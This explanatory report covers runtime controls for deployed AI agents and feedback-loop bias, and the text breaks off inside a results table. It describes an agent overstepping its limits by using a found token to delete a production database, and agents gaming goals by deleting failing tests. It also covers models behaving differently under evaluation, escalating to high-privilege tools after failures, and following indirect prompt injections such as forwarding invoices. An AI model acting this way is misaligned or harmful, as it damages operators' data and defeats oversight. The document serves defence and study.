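# Security controls against anomalous AI actions and biased feedback loops in deployed systems

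## How deployed AI systems act, learn and go wrong

A deployed AI system is one in real use, such as a model that scores loan applications at a bank or one that works through a company's email with permission to send replies. Security controls for such systems are the limits, checks and stop mechanisms that operators apply while the systems run, as distinct from training and testing before release. They address two kinds of problem. A system can take a harmful action within seconds, such as deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. It can also go wrong over months, because its decisions shape the data its next version learns from, and an unfair pattern in the first version may then reappear, sometimes larger, in the third.

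Testing before release catches only part of this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that such tests mostly run in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Their report draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners agreed that these systems need monitoring after release, but best practices and vocabulary are still immature, and detecting drift and capturing feedback loops between people and AI remain open problems.

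### The deployment cycle

A deployed AI system works in a cycle. It receives an input, such as a loan application. The model, a mathematical function whose settings come from training on past examples, turns the input into an output, such as a number, text or an instruction to other software. The output affects the world (the applicant does or doesn't get the money), and a partial record of that effect goes into a database. Developers eventually train a new version of the model on this database. The system's outputs also slightly change the world that its later inputs come from.

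A rule usually turns a prediction into a decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) gives the simplest form of this rule. The model computes an estimate *ŷ* from a person's features *x* (the recorded facts about that person), and the decision *d* is 1 (approve) if *ŷ* exceeds a threshold *τ* and 0 otherwise. The true outcome *y*, such as whether a borrower repays, is unknown at the time of the decision.

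Agents add a much faster cycle inside the slow one. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a database, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). At each step, the model reads its context, which contains the operator's instructions, the user's request and the record of the work so far. It then writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named operation with stated arguments, such as "delete file" with the file's location. Ordinary software outside the model executes the call and adds the result to the context for the next step. A round can take seconds. The model's internal settings stay fixed throughout, but an error can still compound because a wrong conclusion at step three remains in the context the model reads at step four.

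The two cycles need different controls, mainly because harm becomes visible at different points in each. A single tool call can do irreversible damage, so a control on an agent has to act before the call executes or very soon afterwards, without waiting for a person to notice. A runtime limit, which is a restriction that software outside the model enforces while the system is running, is well suited to this. For example, an agent may be allowed to read the customer table but have no password that would let it delete the table. The limit is enforced outside the model because a rule written into the context is just text that the model can misread or fail to follow.

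When a lending model is retrained, each loan refusal can still look reasonable on its own, so a runtime limit would have nothing to block. The fault appears only across thousands of decisions, perhaps as a decline in one group's approval rate from quarter to quarter. Operators have more time to respond than they would to a single anomalous action, and they can change which data they collect, change how they weight it, or stop retraining. However, the records they need to detect the problem may not exist.

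### Anomalous actions and what causes them

An anomalous action is one outside what the operator authorised, or outside the system's normal pattern of behaviour. An action can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. An agent that emails ten thousand customers one night on a legitimate instruction is acting unusually but with authorisation. If an agent has copied confidential files to an outside address every day for a month, the copying is unauthorised but normal for that agent. A detector that compares today's behaviour with last month's would miss it, but a written rule against sending files to that address would catch it.

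Some anomalous actions are simple mistakes, such as when the model confuses a test database with the live one or supplies a made-up argument in a tool call. One wrong call can do serious damage, as when an AI agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a database.

Some anomalous actions come from manipulation. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell which sentences it should obey. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an attacker's instructions in text that the model will read. In the indirect form, the attacker needs no access to the system. For example, an attacker emails a user a request to forward recent invoices to some address. When the user later asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent opens the email, the model treats the request as an instruction, and the next tool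 call forwards the invoices. The user may see only the summary.

Measured attack success rates vary considerably with the counting method. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, in 41 scenarios that covered tool calling, coding and computer use. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Certain attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families, which suggests a general weakness in how models follow instructions rather than a bug in one product.

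*INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks and 19 models, reported higher figures than the competition. An AI judge counted 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, and a simpler rule-based check counted 15.4%. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because these runs had no added defences, while the competition's denominator includes every failed experiment by every participant. Agents also completed fewer tasks when attacked. By the AI judge's count, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 77.5% in normal conditions to 62.6% under injection.

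Even a 0.5% success rate is a serious risk when an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds would be 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ, which reaches 63% at 200 attempts, and an attacker can easily send 200 emails. Real attempts are not independent. A phrasing that fails once will often fail again, which lowers the probability, while an attacker who learns from each failure raises it.

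An agent can also pursue its user's goal by means the user never intended, even without a slip or an attacker. An agent told to make a set of software tests pass may delete the tests that fail, and one told to shorten a queue of complaints may close them unanswered. In both cases, the user left out a constraint that seemed too obvious to state. Such cases are hard to detect because every step serves the stated goal and the log appears to show progress. Testing in advance may not expose them either. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they are under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

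When an agent acts anomalously, the operator often cannot tell why at the time. Limits on what the agent can delete are appealing largely because they help whatever the cause. The repair afterwards depends on the cause. Clearer tool descriptions will do little against an attacker, and filtering hostile text will not fix a badly specified goal.

### Feedback loops, bias and drift

A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs alter its own later inputs, training data or users. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) gives the example of a search engine that learns from clicks. People tend to click the top link, and the engine's developers count clicks as evidence of relevance, so the link stays at the top whether or not it is the best one. Predictive policing also forms a feedback loop when software directs patrols and the resulting arrests become its new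 data.

Bias here means an error that goes in the same direction each time, or a systematic disparity between groups. The European Commission, quoted by Deman, defines it as "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". Unlike random error, bias does not tend to average out over many cases. Bias amplification is the growth of a bias over successive rounds.

Drift is a broader term for any change over time in a system's inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, or in the system's behaviour. It can occur without a feedback loop, as when a recession causes previously safe borrowers to default. A system's own decisions can also cause drift, and an operator who sees only that the measurements have changed will not know whether the cause is the system or something outside it.

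Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, classify feedback loops by which part of the decision process the decision later changes. They distinguish a person's real attributes, *θ*, from the features *x* and the outcome *y*, which only approximate those attributes. They identify five kinds of loop, which cover every example they found in 24 papers on the subject.

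A single lender can have all five. Suppose its model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender approves anyone at 80% or above. Ana, who wants to buy a van for her delivery business, gets an estimate of 74%.

In a sampling loop, a system's decisions change who comes forward. If a lender refuses many applicants from one district, their neighbours hear about it and fewer of them apply the next year. Pagan and colleagues illustrate this with college admissions, where people from a group with low admission rates may stop applying, until the group disappears from the applicant pool.

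Without the van, Ana's business stalls. In this individual loop, the decision has left her less able to repay a year later than she would otherwise have been, so a model that scores her lower is now correct.

A feature loop changes what is measured about a person without changing the person. If the lender had approved Ana's loan, her credit score would have risen if she had repaid it and fallen if she had defaulted. People can also manipulate this loop deliberately, a variant the researchers call adversarial. For example, an applicant may open several lines of credit to improve a score without becoming better able to pay.

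Now suppose the lender grants the loan but charges Ana a higher interest rate because of the 74%. Larger payments make default more likely. If she does default, the record seems to confirm a prediction that helped cause it. This is an outcome loop, and it closes only if the lender uses the recorded outcome again, for example in retraining.

When the lender refuses Ana's application, it never finds out whether she would have repaid. Only approved applicants add a pair of features and outcome to the training data, so if the model is wrong about people like her, the next version's training data will contain little evidence of the error. Pagan and colleagues call this the ML model loop. If the lender could record outcomes for everyone, whatever its decision, this loop would disappear even though retraining continued.

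Which feedback loops are present depends on what the decision causes, and repayment records alone are rarely enough to determine that. A falling credit score looks the same in the database whether Ana's finances have worsened or only her score has. Better measurement would help her only if her finances haven't worsened.

### Whether loops make bias worse

Pagan and colleagues found that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias, and they demonstrate this in a simulated recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. The system decides whether to show each user one particular item. It predicts interest from the share of past recommendations of this kind that the user clicked, shows the item if the prediction exceeds 0.5, and retrains after every round. The researchers switched on one loop at a time and chose starting conditions to suit each.

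| Loop | Bias it can affect | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Representation: the data do not match the population | Group 2 fell from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps |
| Individual | Historical: the data are accurate, but past unfairness shaped the people | Interests polarised and the gap between groups grew |
| Feature | Measurement: the recorded facts misstate a group's real attributes | Group 2's interest started out understated by 0.2; the error fell to about zero after 50,000 steps |
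| Outcome | Measurement | Predictions came to overstate one group's interest by about 0.2 and to understate the other's by as much |
| ML model | Representation | The model soon became accurate for group 1 and took far longer for group 2 |

The imbalance in the sampling result arose because users who received no recommendation left and each newcomer was more likely to belong to whichever group was then larger. The groups began at almost equal size, so the loop was not amplifying an initial shortage of group 2.

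The bias disappeared in the feature loop because each round added accurate new information about what users liked. In the outcome loop, the recommendations themselves had made clicks more or less likely, so retraining on those clicks fitted the model to the effects of its own recommendations. The existence of a loop seems to matter less than whether the data it returns contain independent information about the world.

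These cases are constructed, though, and some of the results follow closely from the assumptions. The individual loop polarises users because the simulation assumes that showing an item always raises interest in it and that withholding the item always lowers that interest. The cases show that each effect is possible, but how often each occurs in real systems has to be measured.

### Positive and negative feedback

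In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer changing systems, a feedback loop is positive if it reinforces a deviation and negative if it dampens one. Pagan and colleagues found writers on machine learning using the terms to mean good and bad instead, which causes confusion.

A small model shows the difference. Let *e*ₜ be the gap between two groups' approval rates in round *t*, and let the loop add *g* times the gap in each round:

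*e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *g*) × *e*ₜ

With *g* = 0.1, the feedback is positive, and a gap of 5 percentage points grows to about 13 after ten rounds. With *g* = −0.1, it is negative, and the same gap shrinks to 1.7. Negative feedback can also make the gap grow in size if it is too strong. At *g* = −2.5, the gap goes from 5 to −7.5 to 11.25, changing direction each round, as might happen if an operator overcorrected after every quarterly report.

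Positive feedback can level off. An approval rate cannot exceed 100%, for example, and such limits can stabilize a reinforcing loop. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether and where a system settles, and whether that state is desirable. The simulated platform was stable with group 2 making up 8.9% of users.

Runaway behaviour is activity or error that keeps growing or repeating because nothing in the system limits or corrects it. It can occur in the fast cycle as easily as in the slow one. For example, an agent that makes two new attempts after each failed tool call will make 1,024 calls in the tenth round of retries if every call fails.

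### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. These include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The duties do not yet apply. A July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market when the duties start must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

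Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults, as well as attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, treats these as separate duties, robustness for unintentional causes and cybersecurity for deliberate ones. On that reading, an agent's mistake falls under robustness and a prompt injection under cybersecurity. An agent that reaches its goal by unintended means is harder to classify, because there is no attacker, and whether there is a "fault" depends on how much the user's instruction is taken to imply.

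The feedback-loop requirement in the European Commission's *Article 15* applies only to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. These systems must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* takes this to mean online learning, where a model updates continuously as data arrive. It finds that feedback loops may still matter for a model trained once on a fixed dataset, under the Article's general requirement of accuracy. A lender that retrains once a year on its own loan book falls somewhere between these two cases, and its model would be just as short of data about people like Ana.

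## Limiting what an agent can reach and how much it can do

An operator can restrict what an agent can reach, such as files, accounts and websites, and cap its calls, running time or spending. These runtime limits hold whatever the model outputs, but they work only as configured, and one wrong setting can leave an agent with far more power than the operator intended.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the event the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He identified the agent as Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered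 a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do this, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that software uses in place of a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for other operations, including deletion. A single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it instructions, deleted the volume and the backups inside it in nine seconds. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, and on Saturday morning its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars.

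Rules in the agent's context prohibited destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked for them. Afterwards the model wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. That statement is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. But the rules clearly did not stop the call.

Railway later recovered the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended its dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to deletions made through the API.

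Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access, but Abdelwahab lists tokens confined to a workspace, a project or an environment, and concedes that the process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Even these narrower tokens might not have been enough, because Railway restricts where they work but not which operations they can perform. If Crane needed to change domains in production, a token confined to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

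When people online accused Crane of giving the agent too much access, the reply was "Didn't give it access, it found it", as quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. For security purposes, access that an agent finds is the same as access it is given, because the agent can use any working credential it can read.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the authority its task requires. The system that holds the resource enforces this limit. For example, a database rejects a delete command from a read-only account. The limit fails when someone gives an account a role that carries more authority than its name suggests, or adds permissions for one job and never removes them.

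On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published joint guidance titled *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. They warn that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. One example is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

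Operators would have less to configure if agents chose lower-privilege tools on their own. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven models did so in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six could do the job. The researchers made low-privilege calls fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, and followed the agent for up to five turns. They counted a tool choice as over-privileged if any tool with a lower privilege level was still untried.

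Six of the eleven models made such a choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was highest for Qwen3-8B, a small model, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The problem got worse after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, but it did so in 13 scenarios after one weaker tool failed and in 35 after two failed. The PocketOS agent similarly looked for a token after a credential mismatch.

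*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that stating each tool's privilege level reduced these premature choices on every model that made them at a measurable rate, while irrelevant text in the same format did not. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to avoid authority it did not need. In the training run they selected, the share of unfamiliar tasks the model completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. If that rate held in real use, an agent handling 1,000 tasks a day would still exceed its authority about eight times a day. Tu and Tu conclude that such training does not replace permission checks and sandboxes.

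### Identities and credentials

Permissions attach to an identity, so an agent that logs in as its user can do everything the user can. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, on 20 August 2026. According to Graham Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency wants each agent to have its own identity, distinct from those of people and other systems. The software that checks logins enforces the separation. Sharing one key among several agents defeats it because the logs show a single name for all of them, and the operator cannot revoke one agent's access without cutting off the rest.

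An agent with its own identity may still act for someone who has no right to what they are asking. The six agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to a company's devices. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that lets someone with few permissions use its broader ones. One remedy is to let the agent take only those actions that both it and the person asking are permitted to take.

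The lifetime of a credential matters as well as its scope. A service can enforce an expiry time by rejecting any access token presented after it. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete and, for high-impact actions, credentials issued only when needed. If PocketOS's token had expired once the domain changes were done, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. But expiry only shortens the period of danger, and an agent can still carry out a nine-second deletion before a fifteen-minute token expires.

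Automatic renewal can undo the benefit of expiring tokens if the renewal software doesn't check whether the task is still running. A similar problem arises when a service checks permissions only once, when the agent starts, and reuses the result. The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit the stale "allow" decision after the operator believes the access has ended.

Turner also reports that the NCSC suggests using a proxy, a program that adds the credential to a request after it leaves the agent. The agent never holds the credential, so it cannot leak it or use it elsewhere. The agent can still misuse the credential through the proxy, which will attach it to a deletion as well as to a harmless query unless a policy engine inspects the request first.

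### Sandboxes and network access

A sandbox confines a program to certain files and devices. An operating system can enforce one with a container, which isolates the program but shares the machine's core software with it. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, provides stronger isolation.

Operators often weaken a sandbox for convenience. To let an agent edit one project, a developer might give it access to a whole home folder, including any access tokens saved there. At PocketOS, the token was on the user's machine, so a sandbox containing only the files for the staging task would probably have kept the agent from reaching it. If the token was in the same project folder, the sandbox would have had to exclude the token's file.

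An agent's network access should be restricted separately. Under a default-deny rule, a firewall or proxy blocks every connection except those to a list of permitted destinations. This can also help when an attacker manipulates the agent. If the attacker sends an email instructing it to upload invoices to their server, the upload fails because the server is not on the list. Overly broad entries weaken this protection. If the list permits a popular file-sharing site, for example, the agent can send files to any account on that site, including the attacker's. The six agencies also warn about outdated lists.

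A list of allowed destinations does not control what the agent does at each one. If the staging task at PocketOS required a connection to Railway, the list would have included it, and the deletion request would have gone through. Where a list does not give enough control, the NCSC suggests proxies that can interpret the particular service's traffic and hold any communication outside agreed limits until a person approves it.

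The NCSC's advice sets out four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external access, where the model itself runs on local hardware. A similar scale for computing ranges from sharing a machine with other work, without isolation, to using dedicated hardware. The NCSC warns that an agent could find and exploit a weak setting or a software flaw to escape its sandbox. It therefore recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration.

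### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of calls that pass in a given time. A common method is the token bucket, whose tokens are simply counters and have nothing to do with access tokens. It works as follows:

1. The bucket starts full, with *b* tokens. This number is its capacity.
2. The limiter adds *r* tokens per second but never fills the bucket above *b*.
3. Each call uses up one token. When the bucket is empty, further calls wait or fail.

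Over any period of *T* seconds, the calls that pass cannot outnumber the tokens available. The bucket holds at most *b* at the start, and at most *rT* arrive during the period, so

calls in *T* seconds ≤ *b* + *rT*

A token bucket with a capacity of 20 and a refill rate of 1 per second allows at most 20 + 1 × 9 = 29 calls in 9 seconds. The capacity leaves room for a short burst of legitimate work, and the refill rate determines the long-run pace. Over an hour, the same bucket allows at most 3,620 calls, just over one per second.

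Such a limiter works well against runaway behaviour. Suppose an agent makes two new attempts after each failed call, with one round of attempts per second. The first call and three rounds of retries use 15 tokens, and the limiter adds 4 in the four seconds before the fourth round. The fourth round brings 16 calls, but the bucket has only 9 tokens, so 9 calls pass and 7 do not. From then on, one call passes each second, however many the agent attempts.

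None of this would have saved PocketOS's database. The bucket above would have allowed 29 deletion calls in nine seconds, and the agent needed only one. A rate limit counts calls regardless of what they do, and any limit loose enough for ordinary work will normally allow the first call. Railway could have used a separate, much stricter bucket for deletions, with a capacity of 1 and one new token a day, but that would have protected only a second volume, not the first. Stopping the first deletion would have required a limit of zero, which is the same as denying permission.

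Where calls are counted also matters. If an agent can start ten sub-agents and each gets its own bucket, together they can make 290 calls in nine seconds. The service that receives the calls is a good place to count them, because the agent cannot alter the count there. The NCSC recommended this kind of limit on 24 November 2026 as a defence against attackers' agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists separate limits for accounts, API tokens and sessions. Using all three makes evasion harder, since an agent that opens a new session to get a fresh allowance still draws on the same account's limit.

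### Budgets for money, steps and time

An agent can obey a rate limit and still run up a large bill. At one call per second and 5 cents a call, a weekend of pointless retries costs about $8,640. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed budget overruns between 2023 and 2026, involving 21 agent frameworks. The incidents come from public reports, so they show that overruns recur across independent projects but not how common they are.

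Many frameworks respond with alerts, which arrive after the money has gone. To hold, a cap has to reserve the cost of a call before the call starts. Let *H* be the cap, *S* the amount already spent, *P* the amount reserved for calls still in progress, and *c* a high estimate of what the next call will cost. The program allows the call only if

*S* + *P* + *c* ≤ *H*

and replaces the reservation with the actual cost when the call finishes. With a cap of $10, $5 spent and $2 reserved, it refuses a call that might cost $4, because the total could reach $11.

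Sub-agents working in parallel can exceed a budget when a program leaves out *P* or updates it too late. Suppose $5 remains and five sub-agents check the balance at once. Each finds enough for a $4 call, and together they spend $20. Khan found this kind of fault in 11 of the catalogued cases and reproduced it in a test, where an unprotected counter exceeded its cap in all 30 runs. A counter with a lock, which makes sub-agents check and reserve one at a time, stayed within its cap in all 30 runs. Khan's tool, written in Rust, prevents the fault because code that spends the same budget twice does not compile. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well.

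A cautious cost estimate ties up money. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so a prepaid service with 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would set aside up to $3,000 a day to spend $500. A more exact method reserved about the right amount but added roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Reasoning models can exceed the cap because they produce hidden intermediate text before they answer. Providers charge for this text, but the usual limit on output length does not cover it, so the operator also needs the provider's own controls on reasoning.

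A budget stored only in an agent's memory is lost when the agent restarts. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a design in which the host, the program that runs the agents, permanently records each budget against the work it covers, so retrying, restarting or renaming the agent cannot create a second one. If a request exceeds the remaining budget, the host suspends ordinary work and records the reason instead of silently reducing the request to fit.

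Caps on steps and time stop failures that a spending limit catches late. A step cap ends a loop of cheap but useless actions, such as several agents passing an ambiguous task back and forth, and a time cap ends a call that hangs. The program that runs the agent can enforce both caps, provided that sub-agents' steps count toward the same total and that stopping the agent also stops any background jobs it started.

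### Official advice and the cost of narrow permissions

In their joint guidance, the six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never with broad or unrestricted access. Until standards mature, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The NCSC's August advice covers a wider range of uses, including agents with considerable autonomy. The NCSC asks operators to begin by deciding how much autonomy a task needs, and tells them not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. It is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

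The NCSC has argued for prevention over later detection. After a series of incidents with frontier models, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in an August 2026 NCSC statement that detection alone after the fact "will not be enough". Detection would probably come too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

These limits also prevent an agent from doing some useful work. An agent with read-only access to orders can tell a customer that a refund is due but cannot issue it. An agent without internet access cannot look up current documentation or install missing software. For high-risk work, the NCSC suggests an isolated environment with tools and information downloaded in advance, but someone then has to predict what the task will need. People often give agents open-ended tasks because they can't predict that.

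In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments.

There is little evidence on how much narrow permissions reduce an agent's usefulness in practice. Removing the high-privilege tools from Yang and colleagues' scenarios would have reduced it very little, but only because the researchers had made sure that the weaker tools could do every job. Tu and Tu's model completed more tasks safely after it learned restraint, which suggests that usefulness and safety can be compatible. But Tu and Tu had also specified in advance how much authority was sufficient for each task, which an operator usually has to guess.

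The usual compromise is to start with narrow access and widen it as needed. In its summary of the joint guidance, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in May, the NCSC recommends starting with tightly bounded pilots and revoking any elevated access once the task is complete. A person or a policy engine must then decide on each request for more access. If requests come too often, people may start approving them without review, or grant broad access again to stop the requests.

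## Checking each action before it runs

Permissions determine in advance which operations an agent can use, but whether an operation is acceptable often depends on its details. A customer service agent with permission to issue refunds can issue one for $20 or $20,000. To tell these apart, an operator can use a policy engine, a program that compares each proposed action with written rules and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person.

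Like other runtime limits, the policy engine runs outside the model. Microsoft tested rules written only in the prompt with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 legitimate ones, and found a policy violation rate of 26.67%. In Microsoft's tests, its own policy engine, the Agent Governance Toolkit, added less than a millisecond per call.

### One tool call from start to finish

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a checking system that works with 14 agent frameworks, the software packages developers use to build agents. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and some of the feedback contains an attacker's instructions. The model responds with a database command that reads the whole user table and then deletes the audit log.

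AEGIS modifies the framework when the agent starts, so that each tool call goes to a checking server before the database. The agent waits for the server's decision. The server extracts the text from the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. An attacker could hide a command deeper than that, so AEGIS treats any call it cannot fully unpack as suspicious.

Next, the server compares the text with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack. The arguments matter more than the tool's name, since a tool with a harmless name can carry a harmful command. The server then checks the call against the operator's own policies. It blocks calls that violate a policy, holds high-risk calls for human review, and allows the rest, which the framework executes as usual. In this case, it blocks the command before the database receives it, and the agent tells the user that the request was rejected.

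The server logs the call and the decision in either case. It signs each record and adds a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that record and the previous record's hash:

*H*ₙ = hash(*record*ₙ, *H*ₙ₋₁)

If someone edits an old record, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the records after it, so an investigator can detect the edit.

Across 1,000 calls, AEGIS's check added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would hardly notice this, since a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false alarm rate of 1.2%. All six were ordinary database queries containing "or" conditions, which resemble a common form of attack.

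The 48 attacks used documented techniques, mostly from the same categories as the patterns, so the perfect score is weak evidence that AEGIS would catch new attacks. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss unfamiliar variants, and it cannot check calls that bypass the modified framework. Long tasks are also likely to be interrupted even at a low false alarm rate. If errors were independent, an agent making 50 calls like those in the test would have a 45% chance (1 − 0.988⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm.

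An operator must also decide what happens if the policy engine crashes. A fail-closed design blocks every action until the engine recovers. This is safer than letting actions run unchecked, but it also stops legitimate work.

### Rules on single actions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing rules in three parts. The trigger names the event that starts the check, the condition determines whether the rule applies, and the response sets what happens next. In their notation, a rule for large refunds could look like this:

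```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check amount_above(200)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a refund, the engine checks the amount. A refund of $150 goes through, while one of $450 waits for a person's approval. A rule with several conditions applies only when all of them are true.

The rule is easy to read, but `amount_above` is a small program that someone has to write correctly. If it ignores currency, a refund of 300 yen, about two dollars, will wait for approval.

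AgentSpec offers three other responses. The engine can stop the task, run a substitute action the operator chose in advance, or tell the model about the violation and let it plan a different step. Only the last depends on the model's judgement.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In 58 of the unflagged cases, the code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Excluding those cases, the rules caught 91%. Of the 31 misses, 22 involved side-channel vulnerabilities, in which code leaks a secret indirectly, for example through how long it takes to run. The researchers also reviewed the 333 flagged programs by hand and judged 58 harmless.

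Without the rules, a robot agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with them it completed none. One rule let the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, so it could pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. In eight driving scenarios that had previously led to traffic violations or a stuck vehicle, the rules prevented the problem every time.

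Wang and colleagues had detailed descriptions of the risks when they wrote these rules, so the results show that the language can express and enforce many kinds of rules, but not how well an operator would anticipate risks without such descriptions.

### Rules on sequences

The refund rule checks each refund separately, so an agent could issue three refunds of $150 on the same order and each would pass. To catch this, the engine has to store earlier refunds and add them up. Microsoft acknowledged in April 2026 that its toolkit did not yet link calls that are each permitted but together do harm.

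Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduce Agent-C, which keeps a trace, a running record of each call, its arguments and its result. Their main example is a shop's customer service agent that must identify a customer before it reads an order. Written as logic, the rule is:

for every time *t*, if the agent reads order *o* at *t*, then there is an earlier time *t′* < *t* at which it looked up a user *u*, and *u* owns *o*

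The lookup must also have succeeded, and the order must exist and belong to the customer. Without the ownership condition, customers could identify themselves correctly and then read someone else's order.

Some rules concern future actions. For example, an agent that opens a file may have to close it later, but no engine can confirm when the file is opened that the agent will close it. Agent-C uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to check whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. It rejects a call only if no continuation could. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error.

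After rejecting a call, Agent-C has the model generate another. If it has access to the model's word-by-word probabilities, it can discard only the failed call and continue from the text before it. Commercial providers usually don't expose these probabilities, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial scenarios to each set, in which the customer pursues something the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an action follows a written policy. The retail results were as follows:

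| Agent and control | Ordinary tasks that followed the policy | Adversarial scenarios that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no control | 37.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no control | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5, no control | 91.9% | 3.9% |
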